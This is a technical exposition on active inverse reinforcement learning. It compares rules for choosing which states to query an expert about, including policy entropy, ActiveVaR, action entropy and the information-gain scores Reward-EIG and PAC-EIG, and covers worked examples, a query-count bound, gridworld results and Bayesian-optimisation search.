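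Computing the score takes little time once the samples exist, but drawing the samples takes much longer. In a grid with 100 states, Lopes and colleagues needed about 12,000 samples, each of which required solving a planning problem. They therefore also tried a shortcut that climbs to a single well-fitting reward in about 50 steps and then draws 20 samples around it, for a total of 70 planning problems. The shortcut can miss rewards that fit equally well but are far from the one it finds.

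Policy entropy also does not measure whether a state matters. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) compared it with a rule that takes more computation and picks the query with the largest expected gain in value. For every possible answer, that rule updates the posterior, replans, and calculates how much better the new policy would do from the agent's current state. The test world was a 21-by-21 grid with two unknown regions of reward or penalty.

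At a discount rate of 0.2, where only the next few steps count, policy entropy did about as well as random queries, because many of its queries were about places too far away to matter. At 0.99 it overtook the expected-gain rule on the fourth and fifth queries. This can happen because the expected-gain rule is optimal only for a single query and doesn't plan ahead for later ones. At 0.999 the expected-gain rule did better again. The agent then spends so long near the goal that briefly crossing a penalty region hardly affects its total reward, and the expected-gain rule concentrated on mapping the goal, while policy entropy focused equally on both regions.

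### A state where the best action is already known

In the appendix to their 2025 paper, Bajgar and colleagues construct a case where policy entropy picks the wrong state for an apprentice. The case has two states with two actions each, and the expert has β = 2. In state 1, the first action gives a reward of 5 or 7 with equal probability and the second gives 1, so the first is better either way. In state 0, each action independently gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner does not know which is better.

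| State | Lead of the first action | Probability | P(expert takes the first action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.999994 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

State 1 has two equally likely values in the last column, which gives an entropy of 1.0 bit. State 0 has three values, with an entropy of −0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 2 × 0.09 log₂ 0.09 = 0.860 bits. The rule therefore picks state 1, where the apprentice has nothing to learn. One answer in state 0 would have reduced the chance of choosing the worse action from 9% to about 2%.

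Asking in state 1 would not help much with learning the reward either, because the expert takes the first action almost every time under both hypotheses. Seeing this a thousand times in a row would raise the probability that the reward is 7 only from 0.50 to 0.58. Entropy is sensitive to any difference between the two probabilities, however small.

The bins in the original rule partly prevent this. With ten bins, 0.9997 and 0.999994 both fall in the top bin, so state 1 scores 0 and the rule correctly picks state 0. The printed counterexample therefore applies only to a version of the rule with no bins or extremely narrow ones. However, the original rule can still pick the wrong state if the expert is less reliable. At β = 0.25, the two probabilities in state 1 are 0.73 and 0.82, which fall in neighbouring bins, so state 1 again scores 1 bit, compared with 0.44 for state 0.

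### Value-at-risk of the apprentice's regret

A robot that has watched someone put a vase in the middle of a table may have learned that vases belong in the middle, that they can go anywhere on the table, or that they go above the cup. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from this kind of ambiguity and ask where acting on the wrong interpretation would cost most. Their method, ActiveVaR, takes the policy π that is optimal for the single most probable reward and calculates its regret from each state under every sampled reward R:

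regret(s, R) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s),

where V*_R(s) is the value of acting optimally from s and V^π_R(s) the value of following π. The score of s is the value-at-risk, a high quantile of these regrets. With the quantile at 0.95, the learner believes there is at most a 5% chance that the regret exceeds the score. The computer sorts the sampled regrets to find the quantile and can add a margin for the limited number of samples. The optimal values are a by-product of sampling, so the only extra work is to evaluate one fixed policy under each reward.

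Brown and colleagues also use this score to decide when to stop: the learner asks no more questions once every state's score falls below a threshold ε. They suggest dividing the regret by the optimal value, so that a threshold of 5% means the apprentice's return is, with high confidence, within 5% of the best possible. Lopes and colleagues' entropy cannot be interpreted in terms of performance in this way.

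In the mud example, suppose the expert has crossed once at B. The probability of light mud is now 0.82, so the apprentice crosses, and it loses 6.9 if the mud is heavy. The probability of heavy mud is 0.18, which is above 5%, so B scores 6.9. A second crossing lowers that probability to 0.047, and the score drops to 0. A 4.7% chance of a catastrophe would also score 0, because a quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. A user who worries about rare disasters has to choose a higher quantile, and the sampler then has to represent the tail of the posterior accurately.

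Brown and colleagues show how the two rules differ on a small grid of squares in four colours. After one demonstration, both rules choose the same first query. For the second, policy entropy picks a state next to a blue square, although every route from that side of the grid must cross blue. ActiveVaR picks a state next to a yellow square, where the apprentice could make an avoidable mistake.

On eight-by-eight grids with 48 random features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than both policy entropy and random queries. Its advantage over random queries is smaller when rewards are dense, because almost any query is then informative. In a sparser grid with a barrier, random queries needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations than ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01.

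ActiveVaR can also learn from critiques of trajectories. Cui and Niekum point out that people are not used to naming the best action for a single state out of context. In their alternative, ARC, the robot shows a trajectory and a person marks the good and bad stretches. ARC picks the trajectory with the highest expected information gain, which requires inference over the ways the person might divide it. Brown and colleagues instead let the apprentice act from the state with the highest value-at-risk and ask for a critique of the result. ActiveVaR reduced regret less per query, so it takes more of the expert's time, but each round took it 0.01 seconds, compared with about 866 seconds for ARC.

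Brown and colleagues drove the car themselves to provide demonstrations in a simulated three-lane motorway. As the number of initial demonstrations grew, the chosen queries moved towards rare situations and corner cases. Regret could not be measured because the true reward was unknown. The table-setting experiment allowed a stricter test, with simulated demonstrations of placing a vase in the centre of a cluttered table or a spoon in a bowl. For each query, the robot generated 50 arrangements of the objects and asked about the one with the highest value-at-risk, measured as distance from the right position. Over 100 trials, this gave smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements. The 0.95 value-at-risk also stayed above the actual worst error and came closer to it with each demonstration. This supports using it as a stopping rule, at least when the demonstrations fit the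 learner's model as well as these did.

### Regret that comes from a later choice

The regret from a state includes every mistake the apprentice might make afterwards, and Bajgar and colleagues use this in their counterexample to ActiveVaR. In the first of two states, one action gives +2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action gives +10 and the other −10, and both end the task. The learner knows the possible rewards in each state but not which action gives which reward.

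A wrong choice costs 4 in the first state and 20 in the second. With γ = 0.9, an apprentice that starts in the first state and gets both choices wrong loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. The chance of that is one in four, so the 0.9 quantile of the regret is 22 from the first state and 20 from the second. ActiveVaR therefore asks about the first state, although most of the 22 comes from the second. (Bajgar and colleagues print scores half as large, which are the average regrets, but the order is the same, and in both versions the rule goes wrong whenever γ exceeds 0.8.)

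Suppose the task starts in either state with equal probability and the expert's answer settles which action is better in the state queried. The average regret is 10.5 before any query. Asking about the first state lowers it to 9.5, and asking about the second lowers it to 1.

To fix this, they suggest scoring a state by its immediate regret, the value lost through the choice made in that state alone. In this example, the problem also disappears if the expert answers with a whole trajectory, because a trajectory that starts in the first state passes through the second. Their objection is conceptual, and they still call ActiveVaR a strong option.

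### Action entropy along a trajectory

Neither of these rules was designed for whole trajectories as answers. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed one that is, in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration* (2023). The computer averages the expert's action probabilities over the posterior to get a single prediction π̂(a | s), and scores a starting state s₀ by the total entropy it expects along the way:

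score(s₀) = E[ Σ_t H(π̂(· | s_t)) ], with H(π̂(· | s)) = −Σ_a π̂(a | s) log π̂(a | s).

The expectation is over trajectories that start in s₀ and follow π̂. The rule requires only the averaged probabilities and some simulated trajectories. It favours starting states from which the expert will pass through many states where the next move is hard to predict.

Action entropy measures how unpredictable the expert's action is, whereas policy entropy measures how much the sampled rewards disagree about the expert's action probabilities. An action can be unpredictable even when every sample agrees on those probabilities. At B the averaged probability of crossing is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and at C it is 0.5.

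| State | Policy entropy (bits) | Action entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.286 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 |

For a single action, the rule therefore ranks the useless state C above B. Even a perfect expert would not fix this, because the two routes at C are equally good and the expert has no reason to prefer either.

### The jail

In this example the learner wastes a query, but in the six-by-six grid that Bajgar and colleagues designed, the same fault stops learning altogether. No action has any effect in the grid's jail square, so a Boltzmann-rational expert there takes each of the five actions with probability one fifth under every possible reward. The entropy is therefore log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions. The expert also stays in jail for the rest of the trajectory, so every further step adds another 2.32 bits and no other starting state can score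 higher.

The learner asks the expert to start in jail and receives a string of random actions, which leaves the posterior unchanged. The scores depend only on the posterior, so the learner keeps querying the jail until the budget runs out. In the 2025 experiments, the learner queried only the jail when it used action entropy, while with either information-gain rule it learned an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs. If the learner may also query states where the task has already ended, the single-action version of action entropy gets stuck in the same way in any environment that has such states, because actions have no effect there.

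Forbidding queries in jails and finished tasks would not fully remove the fault, which also appears in milder forms. On grids with random rewards and no jail, Bajgar and colleagues found in 2024 that choosing queries by action entropy worked better than choosing them at random at first, but then levelled off. Their explanation is that the expert's moves are hard to predict early on mainly because the learner knows little about the reward. As it learns more, the remaining unpredictability comes increasingly from near-ties between actions, and the rule keeps selecting states where these occur. In the 2025 comparison on eight-by-eight grids, the rule's performance improved little after about 50 queries.

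### What the cheap rules still offer

Speed is an advantage over methods that repeat the inference for every possible answer, such as ARC and the expected-gain rule. Cohn and colleagues found that when computing time was limited, a hybrid of policy entropy and expected gain could outperform either method alone. The speed advantage is much smaller if the alternative also works from existing samples. Bajgar and colleagues report that in their 2025 experiments, drawing the samples took between 5 seconds and about 5 minutes per query, while computing any of the scores, including their own, took negligible time by comparison.

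ActiveVaR has remained the most competitive of the three. In the 2025 tests on eight-by-eight grids, where the task could start anywhere, it learned about as much about the reward as the information-gain rules did, and the apprentice's regret was similar. On ten-by-ten grids with only two possible starting states, it did worse than a rule that gives more weight to the states the apprentice is expected to visit.

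## Choosing queries by expected information gain

Expected information gain scores a query by the average reduction in the learner's uncertainty that its answer will bring. This measures the answer's usefulness directly, whereas policy entropy, value-at-risk and action entropy measure things that often accompany a useful answer. Bajgar and colleagues adapted expected information gain in 2024 to experts who answer with whole trajectories. They describe it as the most common score in Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which experiment to run next.

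The score depends on what the learner is uncertain about. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) propose Reward-EIG for learning the reward and PAC-EIG for learning to act well.

### Entropy and mutual information

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

In the mud example, the learner starts with two equally likely penalties, or 1 bit of uncertainty. A crossing at B raises the probability of light mud to 0.82, which leaves 0.684 bits. A detour lowers that probability to 0.11, which leaves 0.503 bits. The learner expects a crossing with probability 0.55 and a detour with probability 0.45, so the average uncertainty after the answer is 0.55 × 0.684 + 0.45 × 0.503 = 0.603 bits. The expected information gain at B is therefore 1 − 0.603 = 0.397 bits.

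This difference is the mutual information between the reward R and the answer Y. It is symmetric, so there are two ways to calculate it:

I(R; Y) = H(R) − H(R | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

H(R | Y) is the average uncertainty about the reward that remains after the answer. H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the reward, so it measures the expert's randomness. The learner can calculate H(Y) − H(Y | R) using only predictions of what the expert will do, without working out a new posterior for every possible answer.

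| State | H(Y), bits | H(Y \| R), bits | Expected information gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| B | 0.993 | 0.595 | 0.397 |
| C | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

(Entries are rounded.)

Information gain subtracts the expert's randomness from H(Y), the action entropy that ranked C above B in the previous section. This leaves a score of zero at A and C, and also in the jail, where 2.32 − 2.32 = 0. Information gain also avoids the mistake that policy entropy makes in the two-state counterexample. It gives 0.00015 bits to the state where the apprentice has already learned the better action and 0.085 bits to the state where it hasn't.

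Expected gain is an average over the possible answers, so a single answer can leave the learner less certain than before. After two crossings at B, the probability of light mud is 0.95 and the remaining entropy is 0.27 bits. A detour would then raise the entropy to 0.86 bits, but the expected gain from asking again is still positive, at 0.085 bits, because a detour is now unlikely.

### Reward-EIG

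Reward-EIG scores a starting state s₀ by the mutual information between the reward and the trajectory τ that the expert would produce from there. The computer takes N reward functions from the posterior, together with their action values. For each reward Rᵢ it simulates a Boltzmann-rational expert who starts at s₀, which gives a trajectory τᵢ. It then compares the probability of τᵢ under Rᵢ with its average probability under all the samples:

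gain(s₀) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ p(τᵢ | Rᵢ) / p̄(τᵢ) ], where p̄(τᵢ) = (1/N) Σₖ p(τᵢ | Rₖ).

Each probability is a product of the expert's action probabilities along the trajectory. The chances of ending up in one state rather than another after an action are the same under every reward, so they cancel in the ratio. Simulating several trajectories per reward makes the estimate less noisy.

At B, a simulated expert who faces light mud and crosses contributes log₂(0.9/0.55) = 0.71, because a crossing is more likely with light mud than on average. One who faces light mud and takes the detour by mistake contributes log₂(0.1/0.45) = −2.17. With heavy mud, a crossing contributes −1.46 and a detour 0.83. These four cases make up 45%, 5%, 10% and 40% of the simulations, so the average contribution is again 0.397.

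With N samples, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits, because the average in the denominator includes the reward that produced the trajectory. For 250 samples, this limit is about 8 bits. A single choice among five actions can yield at most 2.32 bits, so the limit matters only for long trajectories.

The information gain from a trajectory is the sum of the gains from its actions, each calculated given what the earlier actions revealed. Suppose half of all walks from A reach B regardless of the mud's penalty, and no other choice on the way depends on the penalty. Starting at A then has an expected gain of about 0.2 bits, even though the first action reveals nothing.

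Whether to ask for trajectories or single actions depends on how much of the expert's time each takes. In the random grid of their 2024 experiments, Bajgar and colleagues found that a whole trajectory was more useful than a single action. But trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the same number of single actions, each from a freshly chosen state, was more useful than one trajectory. Trajectories therefore make sense if an expert can demonstrate nine steps about as easily as choose one action. In the six-by-six grid with mud, water and lava, single actions lost most of their disadvantage, because almost all the information was in a few squares.

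Reward-EIG also needs no special treatment for policy invariance, because differences between reward functions that no answer can reveal add nothing to any query's score. Those differences remain in the posterior, so its entropy may stop falling only because the learner can learn nothing more from this environment.

### When the learner only wants to act well

Suppose the muddy square's penalty is equally likely to be 5 or 15. An expert with β = 0.2 crosses more often when the penalty is 5, so Reward-EIG scores the square at about 0.07 bits. But the answer wouldn't change an apprentice's route, because crossing is better with either penalty.

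The most direct remedy would be to choose the query that most reduces the apprentice's expected regret, much as Cohn and colleagues' expected-gain rule does. Bajgar and colleagues think this requires too much computation to be practical when a sampler has to be rerun for every possible answer.

They also considered information gain about the apprentice's regret, but rejected it because of an example. An apprentice can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two other actions. One of these is worth +50 and the other −100, but the apprentice does not know which is which. Picking one of them at random is worth −25 on average, so the apprentice takes the safe action, and its regret is certain to be 50. The learner already knows this regret, so no answer can reduce uncertainty about it. The state would therefore score 0, even though the apprentice is certainly making a mistake that one answer could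 correct.

PAC-EIG therefore looks at each alternative action separately. If π(s) is the apprentice's action in state s, its immediate regret relative to another action a is

R*(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}.

In the example, this number is 50 for one alternative and 0 for the other. The learner doesn't know which is which, so it has something to learn. PAC-EIG replaces the exact number with one of three labels.

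| Label | Immediate regret relative to a |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| Approximately correct | above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε |
| Not correct | (1 − γ)ε or more |

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means the goal from the opening section, a regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor 1 − γ converts the tolerance for a whole task into a tolerance for one decision, because an apprentice that loses less than (1 − γ)ε at every step loses less than (1 − γ)ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε in total.

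The calculation then runs as follows.

1. The sampler draws M sets of action values from the posterior.
2. In each state, the computer sets the apprentice's action to the one that is best in the largest share of samples.
3. For every sample, it labels every alternative action in every state.
4. For every sample, it simulates an expert trajectory from s₀.
5. It calculates the trajectory's probability twice, once by averaging the expert's action probabilities over the samples with the same labels and once by averaging over all samples. The score is the mean logarithm of the ratio.

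The apprentice policy in step 2 is only for choosing queries and should not be deployed before the learning is finished. In the example above, it would choose a risky action, with a reward of either +50 or −100, because each risky action is best in half the samples and the safe action is never best.

At B, with ε = 5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.5. If the apprentice crosses, its action is correct with light mud but incorrect with heavy mud, where it loses 6.9. These labels distinguish the two hypotheses, so PAC-EIG also gives 0.397 bits. With penalties of 5 and 15, crossing is correct under both hypotheses, so PAC-EIG gives 0.

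### Weighting by visits, and two difficulties with the labels

PAC-EIG gives a wrong action in a rarely visited state the same weight as one in a state where every episode starts. This suits a user who wants a policy that is reliable from any starting point. When the task always begins in the same few states, Bajgar and colleagues multiply the immediate regret in each state by ν(s), the expected discounted number of times the apprentice visits it. The limits for the labels stay the same. The weights follow from the fact that the apprentice's expected regret exactly equals the sum over all states of ν(s) times the immediate regret. If the apprentice wrongly avoids a good region, the loss still counts, because it is part of the immediate regret in the state where the apprentice turns away.

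The definition above gives a tiny loss a different label from no loss at all, a problem that the weights make more important. With ε = 100, the limit at B rises to 10, so crossing heavy mud becomes approximately correct. The apprentice's choice is then acceptable under both hypotheses, yet B still scores 0.397 bits because light and heavy mud have different labels. An appendix to the same paper gives the ranges as 0 to ε/2, ε/2 to ε, and above ε. With these ranges, both hypotheses fall in the lowest one and B scores 0. The appendix's version fits the purpose of the weights better, because states with small weights also score 0 under it, whereas they keep two possible labels under the main definition.

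Another problem is that step 5 needs several samples with identical labels. An eight-by-eight grid with five actions has 64 × 4 = 256 labels, and the 2025 experiments used 250 samples on it. Early in learning, two samples will rarely agree on every label. If no two agree, each group contains a single sample, and the PAC-EIG estimate equals the Reward-EIG estimate. In the journal version, Bajgar and colleagues suggest using only the labels of states near the trajectory to save computation. This also lets more samples share a group.

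### Why the learner must eventually finish

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches the PAC goal after a finite expected number of queries, and describe this as the first such guarantee for active learning from an expert who makes mistakes. The proofs are in supplementary material that referees may not have reviewed. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, logarithms are natural, and the expert gives one action per query.

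Suppose no policy meets the goal yet, so the apprentice loses at least ε with probability greater than δ. Whenever it loses that much, its immediate regret must be at least (1 − γ)ε in some state, since otherwise the losses would add up to less than ε. This state can vary between candidate rewards, but there are only |S| states, so at least one of them has regret this large with probability δ/|S| or more.

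*The expert's answer there is informative.* The apprentice's action in that state is the one most likely to be best, so it is best with probability at least 1/|A|. There is also some alternative a′ that beats it by (1 − γ)ε or more with probability at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)). The expert behaves differently in these two cases. If the apprentice's action is best, the expert takes it at least as often as a′. If a′ is better by (1 − γ)ε, a Boltzmann-rational expert takes a′ at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often as the apprentice's action. Pinsker's inequality converts a gap between two sets of probabilities into a minimum amount of information. The result is Theorem 1, which holds for δ up to ½: while no policy meets the goal, some state offers an expected information gain about the labels of at least

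g = δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|).

The middle label is useful because, without it, acceptable and unacceptable actions could differ by an arbitrarily small amount, and the expert would behave almost identically in both cases.

*The uncertainty runs out.* Each label has three possible values and therefore an entropy of at most log 3. The apprentice's action in a state can change during learning, so the proof counts the labels for every possible apprentice action, |S||A|(|A| − 1) in all. The initial entropy h is then at most log 3 times that number. Every query removes at least g on average until the learner reaches the goal, and the entropy cannot fall below 0. Theorem 2 follows: the expected number of queries is at most h/g. With the largest possible h, this is

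4 log 3 · |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

Reward-EIG has no such guarantee. The entropy of a continuous reward has no lower limit, so the argument that the uncertainty must run out does not apply.

### How loose the bound is

For a grid with 64 states and 4 actions, with β = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the initial entropy is at most 844 and the guaranteed gain is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per query. The bound is their ratio, about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ queries, which an expert answering one query per second would take about 900 years to complete.

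The ten-by-ten grid experiment used a different setting, with 100 states, five actions, β = 4 and a stricter tolerance of ε = 0.1. The visit-weighted version of PAC-EIG reached its goal within about 50 queries, whereas the formula gives about 9 × 10¹² queries for these values.

Bajgar and colleagues note that seeing a perfect expert act once in each state is enough to determine an optimal policy, which means 64 queries in the smaller grid. The formula still gives about 9 × 10⁸ queries, even as β goes to infinity. Most of the excess therefore comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions that every label is completely uncertain and independent of the others, and that every query yields only the smallest possible gain. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and they suggest reducing |S| to the number of states reachable from the starting points.

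The theorem shows that PAC-EIG, unlike action entropy in the jail, cannot repeat useless queries forever. Doubling the number of states or halving a small ε quadruples the worst-case bound, and halving δ doubles it.

The theorem does not show that PAC-EIG needs fewer queries than random choice. A random query picks the informative state with probability 1/|S|, so the same proof gives random queries a bound that is |S| times larger but still finite. Neither bound gives the number of queries a method will need. The theorem also assumes exact scores, and an estimate from a few hundred samples could not detect a gain of 3 × 10⁻⁸.

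The guarantee also holds on average over rewards drawn from the learner's prior and answers from an expert with the assumed β. If the prior or β is wrong, the learner may calculate that it has reached the goal when it hasn't.

### The gridworld experiments

Bajgar and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of grid. They ran each experiment with 16 random seeds, starting with no demonstrations and allowing 150 queries. The expert could stay put or move in four directions, and one action in ten was random.

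| Grid | Unknown rewards | β | Expert's answer | Posterior samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 with jail | 3 | 4 | whole trajectory | 100 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 2 | one action, or up to 5 steps | 250 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 4 | one action | 500 |

The six-by-six grid was mainly a demonstration of how action entropy fails, and the two information-gain rules did about equally well there. In the larger grids, every square had its own random reward. The task could start anywhere in the eight-by-eight grid, but only in two squares of the ten-by-ten grid.

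On the eight-by-eight grid, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG both left less uncertainty about the reward than random queries, policy entropy and action entropy did, and their apprentices had lower regret. ActiveVaR performed about as well as they did. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG also differed little from each other on either measure. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that learning the reward and learning to act well are closely related when the task can start anywhere. The shortage of samples with matching labels may also have contributed to the similarity, if the computer used the labels of all states.

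The two goals diverged on the ten-by-ten grid. Visit-weighted PAC-EIG brought the true regret to zero by query 50. By then the apprentice also met the PAC goal with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, according to the learner's own posterior. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR learned the reward about equally well, but both had higher regret. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as those two, so the advantage came from the weighting. A learner that knows where the task begins can ignore most of the grid, whereas a rule that weights every state equally uses the expert's time on states the apprentice will hardly ever visit.

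The comparison did not include a visit-weighted ActiveVaR, so it leaves open whether information gain has an advantage over value-at-risk when both account for visits. The results on reward learning in this grid are also less reliable than those on regret, which Bajgar and colleagues calculated from the true rewards. The usual entropy estimate worked poorly with 100 unknown rewards, so they instead used the entropy of a normal distribution fitted to the samples.

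The conditions in all these tests strongly favoured the learner. It was given the dynamics and the expert's β, and the grids were small enough to score every state. The experts were simulations that followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, and the random rewards came from the learner's prior distribution. The experiments show which rules use answers well when the learner's model is right, but they provide little evidence about how many answers a human driver would have to give.

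### Beyond small grids

In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues left continuous states to future work. Their 2026 paper on QVIRL applies one of the two rules, Reward-EIG, to such states. They first tested it on random eight-by-eight grids, with up to 30 queries and five-step trajectories. The learner did nearly as well with QVIRL's approximate posterior as with ValueWalk's samples, but it stopped improving after ten queries with AVRIL's overconfident posterior.

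On the spacecraft landing task, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both did substantially better, averaged over ten runs, than random queries, the only baseline. The learner began with one expert trajectory, and each query returned a ten-step segment. The test did not include PAC-EIG, whose bound grows with the square of the number of states and so would not extend to this task.

The expert was again simulated, this time by a trained network with β = 3, and the learner was given this value. Bajgar and colleagues also had to modify the simulator so that a flight could start from any chosen position and speed, which is not possible with a real spacecraft.

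Information gain can also guide choices other than the starting state. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to choose the dynamics under which the expert acts, and proves that the error in transferring the reward falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

Continuous tasks have too many starting states to score every one. In the landing task, the learner chose from 100 candidates taken from recorded expert flights, so it could not query states the expert had never encountered.

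## Using Bayesian optimisation to find the best query

A score such as Reward-EIG measures how useful a query is, but the learner still has to find the query with the highest score. A continuous task has too many queries to score them all, and estimating each score takes many simulated answers. Bayesian optimisation can find a good query with fewer simulated answers, before the learner asks the expert anything.

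### Why a score is expensive

A single simulated answer gives a poor estimate of a query's information gain. At state B in the mud example, the gain is 0.397 bits, but estimates from single answers have a standard deviation of 0.89 bits. Averaging 40 simulated answers gives a standard error of 0.14 bits, and reducing it to 0.05 bits takes about 320 answers.

The estimate is also biased, because the formula takes the logarithm of an average over a limited number of sampled rewards. More simulated answers do not remove this bias, but more reward samples reduce it. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports that for most problems the mean squared error of such nested estimates falls no faster than the amount of computation raised to the power −2/3. Halving the typical error therefore takes at least eight times the computation, compared with four times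 for an ordinary average.

### Dividing simulations between starting states

Bajgar et al. (2024) simulated 40 trajectories per starting state, two for each of 20 sampled rewards. Doing this for every square of the seven-by-seven grid takes 1,960 trajectories per round, most of them from squares that are clearly not the best starting state. Their alternative simulates a few trajectories from every square, then runs the remaining trajectories from the squares where they are most likely to help identify the best one.

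For each square s, the computer keeps a normal distribution over the gain, with mean μ_s and standard deviation σ_s. It starts from a prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. After n simulated trajectories with average contribution ē and noise ε_s, the update is

1/σ_s² = 1/σ₀² + n/ε_s²

μ_s = σ_s² (μ₀/σ₀² + nē/ε_s²).

The next trajectory starts from the square with the highest upper confidence bound, μ_s + 3σ_s. Suppose the prior is very wide and the noise is 0.9 bits. A square with an average of 0.6 after 36 trajectories has σ_s = 0.15 and a bound of 1.05. A square with an average of 0.4 after only 9 trajectories has σ_s = 0.3 and a bound of 1.3, so it gets the next trajectory. Every trajectory that starts in the jail contributes exactly zero, so the jail's bound soon drops and the computer stops simulating there.

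Bajgar and colleagues call this Bayesian optimisation, but it has no Gaussian process linking the squares, so a simulation from one square does not improve the estimates for its neighbours. Rainforth and colleagues treat this kind of adaptive allocation as an addition to enumeration and list Bayesian optimisation separately. Independent estimates make sense in a grid, where a jail can be next to an ordinary path. But every square needs some simulations of its own, so the method cannot handle a continuous range of queries.

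On the seven-by-seven grid, equal allocation needed about twice as many simulated trajectories as adaptive allocation to leave the same uncertainty about the reward. With the same number of trajectories, a round took 6.6 seconds with adaptive allocation and 6.2 seconds with equal allocation, plus 20 seconds in both cases to draw the reward samples. If doubling the trajectories doubles the 6.2 seconds, adaptive allocation reduces the time for a round of similar quality from about 32 seconds to 27, or by 18%.

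With equal budgets, the adaptive method also made better use of the expert's answers, because more accurate scores led to better queries. Equal allocation can match this by running more simulations, so the saving is in computer time. The expert's only direct benefit is waiting about six seconds less between questions.

The saving in simulations may be larger on bigger grids. In initial tests, Bajgar and colleagues spread a quarter of the usual number of simulations over all the squares and let the rest grow only with the grid's side length, and performance tended not to drop. This approach can reduce the number of simulations by at most a factor of four, because the first quarter still grows with the number of squares. Their 2025 paper uses the standard Monte Carlo estimate instead.

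### Sharing information between similar queries

A Gaussian process over the queries removes the need to simulate from each of them, as long as similar queries have similar gains. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Draw reward functions from the posterior, with their action values.
2. Choose a few queries spread over the whole range. For each, simulate the expert's answers and estimate the information gain and its standard error.
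3. Fit a Gaussian process to the estimates, using the squared standard errors as noise variances.
4. Find the query with the highest acquisition score, simulate answers to it and add the new estimate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the simulation budget runs out or no other query looks likely to be better.
6. Put the query with the highest predicted gain to the expert.
7. Add the real answer to the data and compute a new posterior. The gains have now changed, so the search starts again.

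Step 6 uses the prediction because the highest single estimate may be highest only by luck. For step 4, *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (Frazier and Wang, 2015) recommends expected improvement when evaluations are noise-free and the knowledge gradient, a generalisation of expected improvement, when they are noisy.

The gains in this example are invented. The expert can start at any of 33 positions along a road, numbered 0 to 32. With noise as large as at B, 10,000 simulated answers per position give a standard error of 0.009 bits, which is small enough to ignore here. The Gaussian process is Brownian motion, which is easy to work out by hand. The predicted gain follows a straight line between two evaluated positions. The standard deviation at a point between them is 0.03√(ab/(a + b)), where a and b are the point's distances from the two positions. Each position's upper bound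 is its predicted gain plus three standard deviations. The computer evaluates the position with the highest upper bound and stops when no remaining bound exceeds the best gain found.

| Evaluation | Position | Predicted gain | Upper bound | Gain found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0, 16, 32 | – | – | 0.05, 0.28, 0.16 |
| 4 | 21 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 23 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
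| 7 | 19 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 22 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 18 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The search finds the best position, 20, at the sixth evaluation and uses four more to rule out the alternatives. The ten evaluations take 100,000 simulated answers, compared with 330,000 for evaluating all 33 positions. The expert answers one question in either case.

The result depends on the assumption that gains change gradually. If position 8 were a junction with a gain of 0.5, the search would miss it, because the upper bound there is only 0.345.

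### Evidence from experimental design

The best evidence for this kind of search comes from outside inverse reinforcement learning. *Efficient Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models* (Kleinegesse and Gutmann, 2018) uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement to decide when to count infections in a simulated epidemic. The search maximises the mutual information between the counts and the infection rate. It needed about 20 evaluations to choose eight measurement times together, whereas a grid of 40 possible times has 76,904,685 combinations of eight.

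However, few experimenters would try every combination of times, and evenly spaced times did almost as well as optimised ones, with mutual information of 1.21 compared with 1.27. In a second model, which included recovery from the disease, the figures were 1.08 and 1.10. Kleinegesse and Gutmann explain that careful design matters less when the experimenter can take many measurements. *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models via Mutual Information* (2020) repeats the search after each real observation, as an active learner would after each answer.

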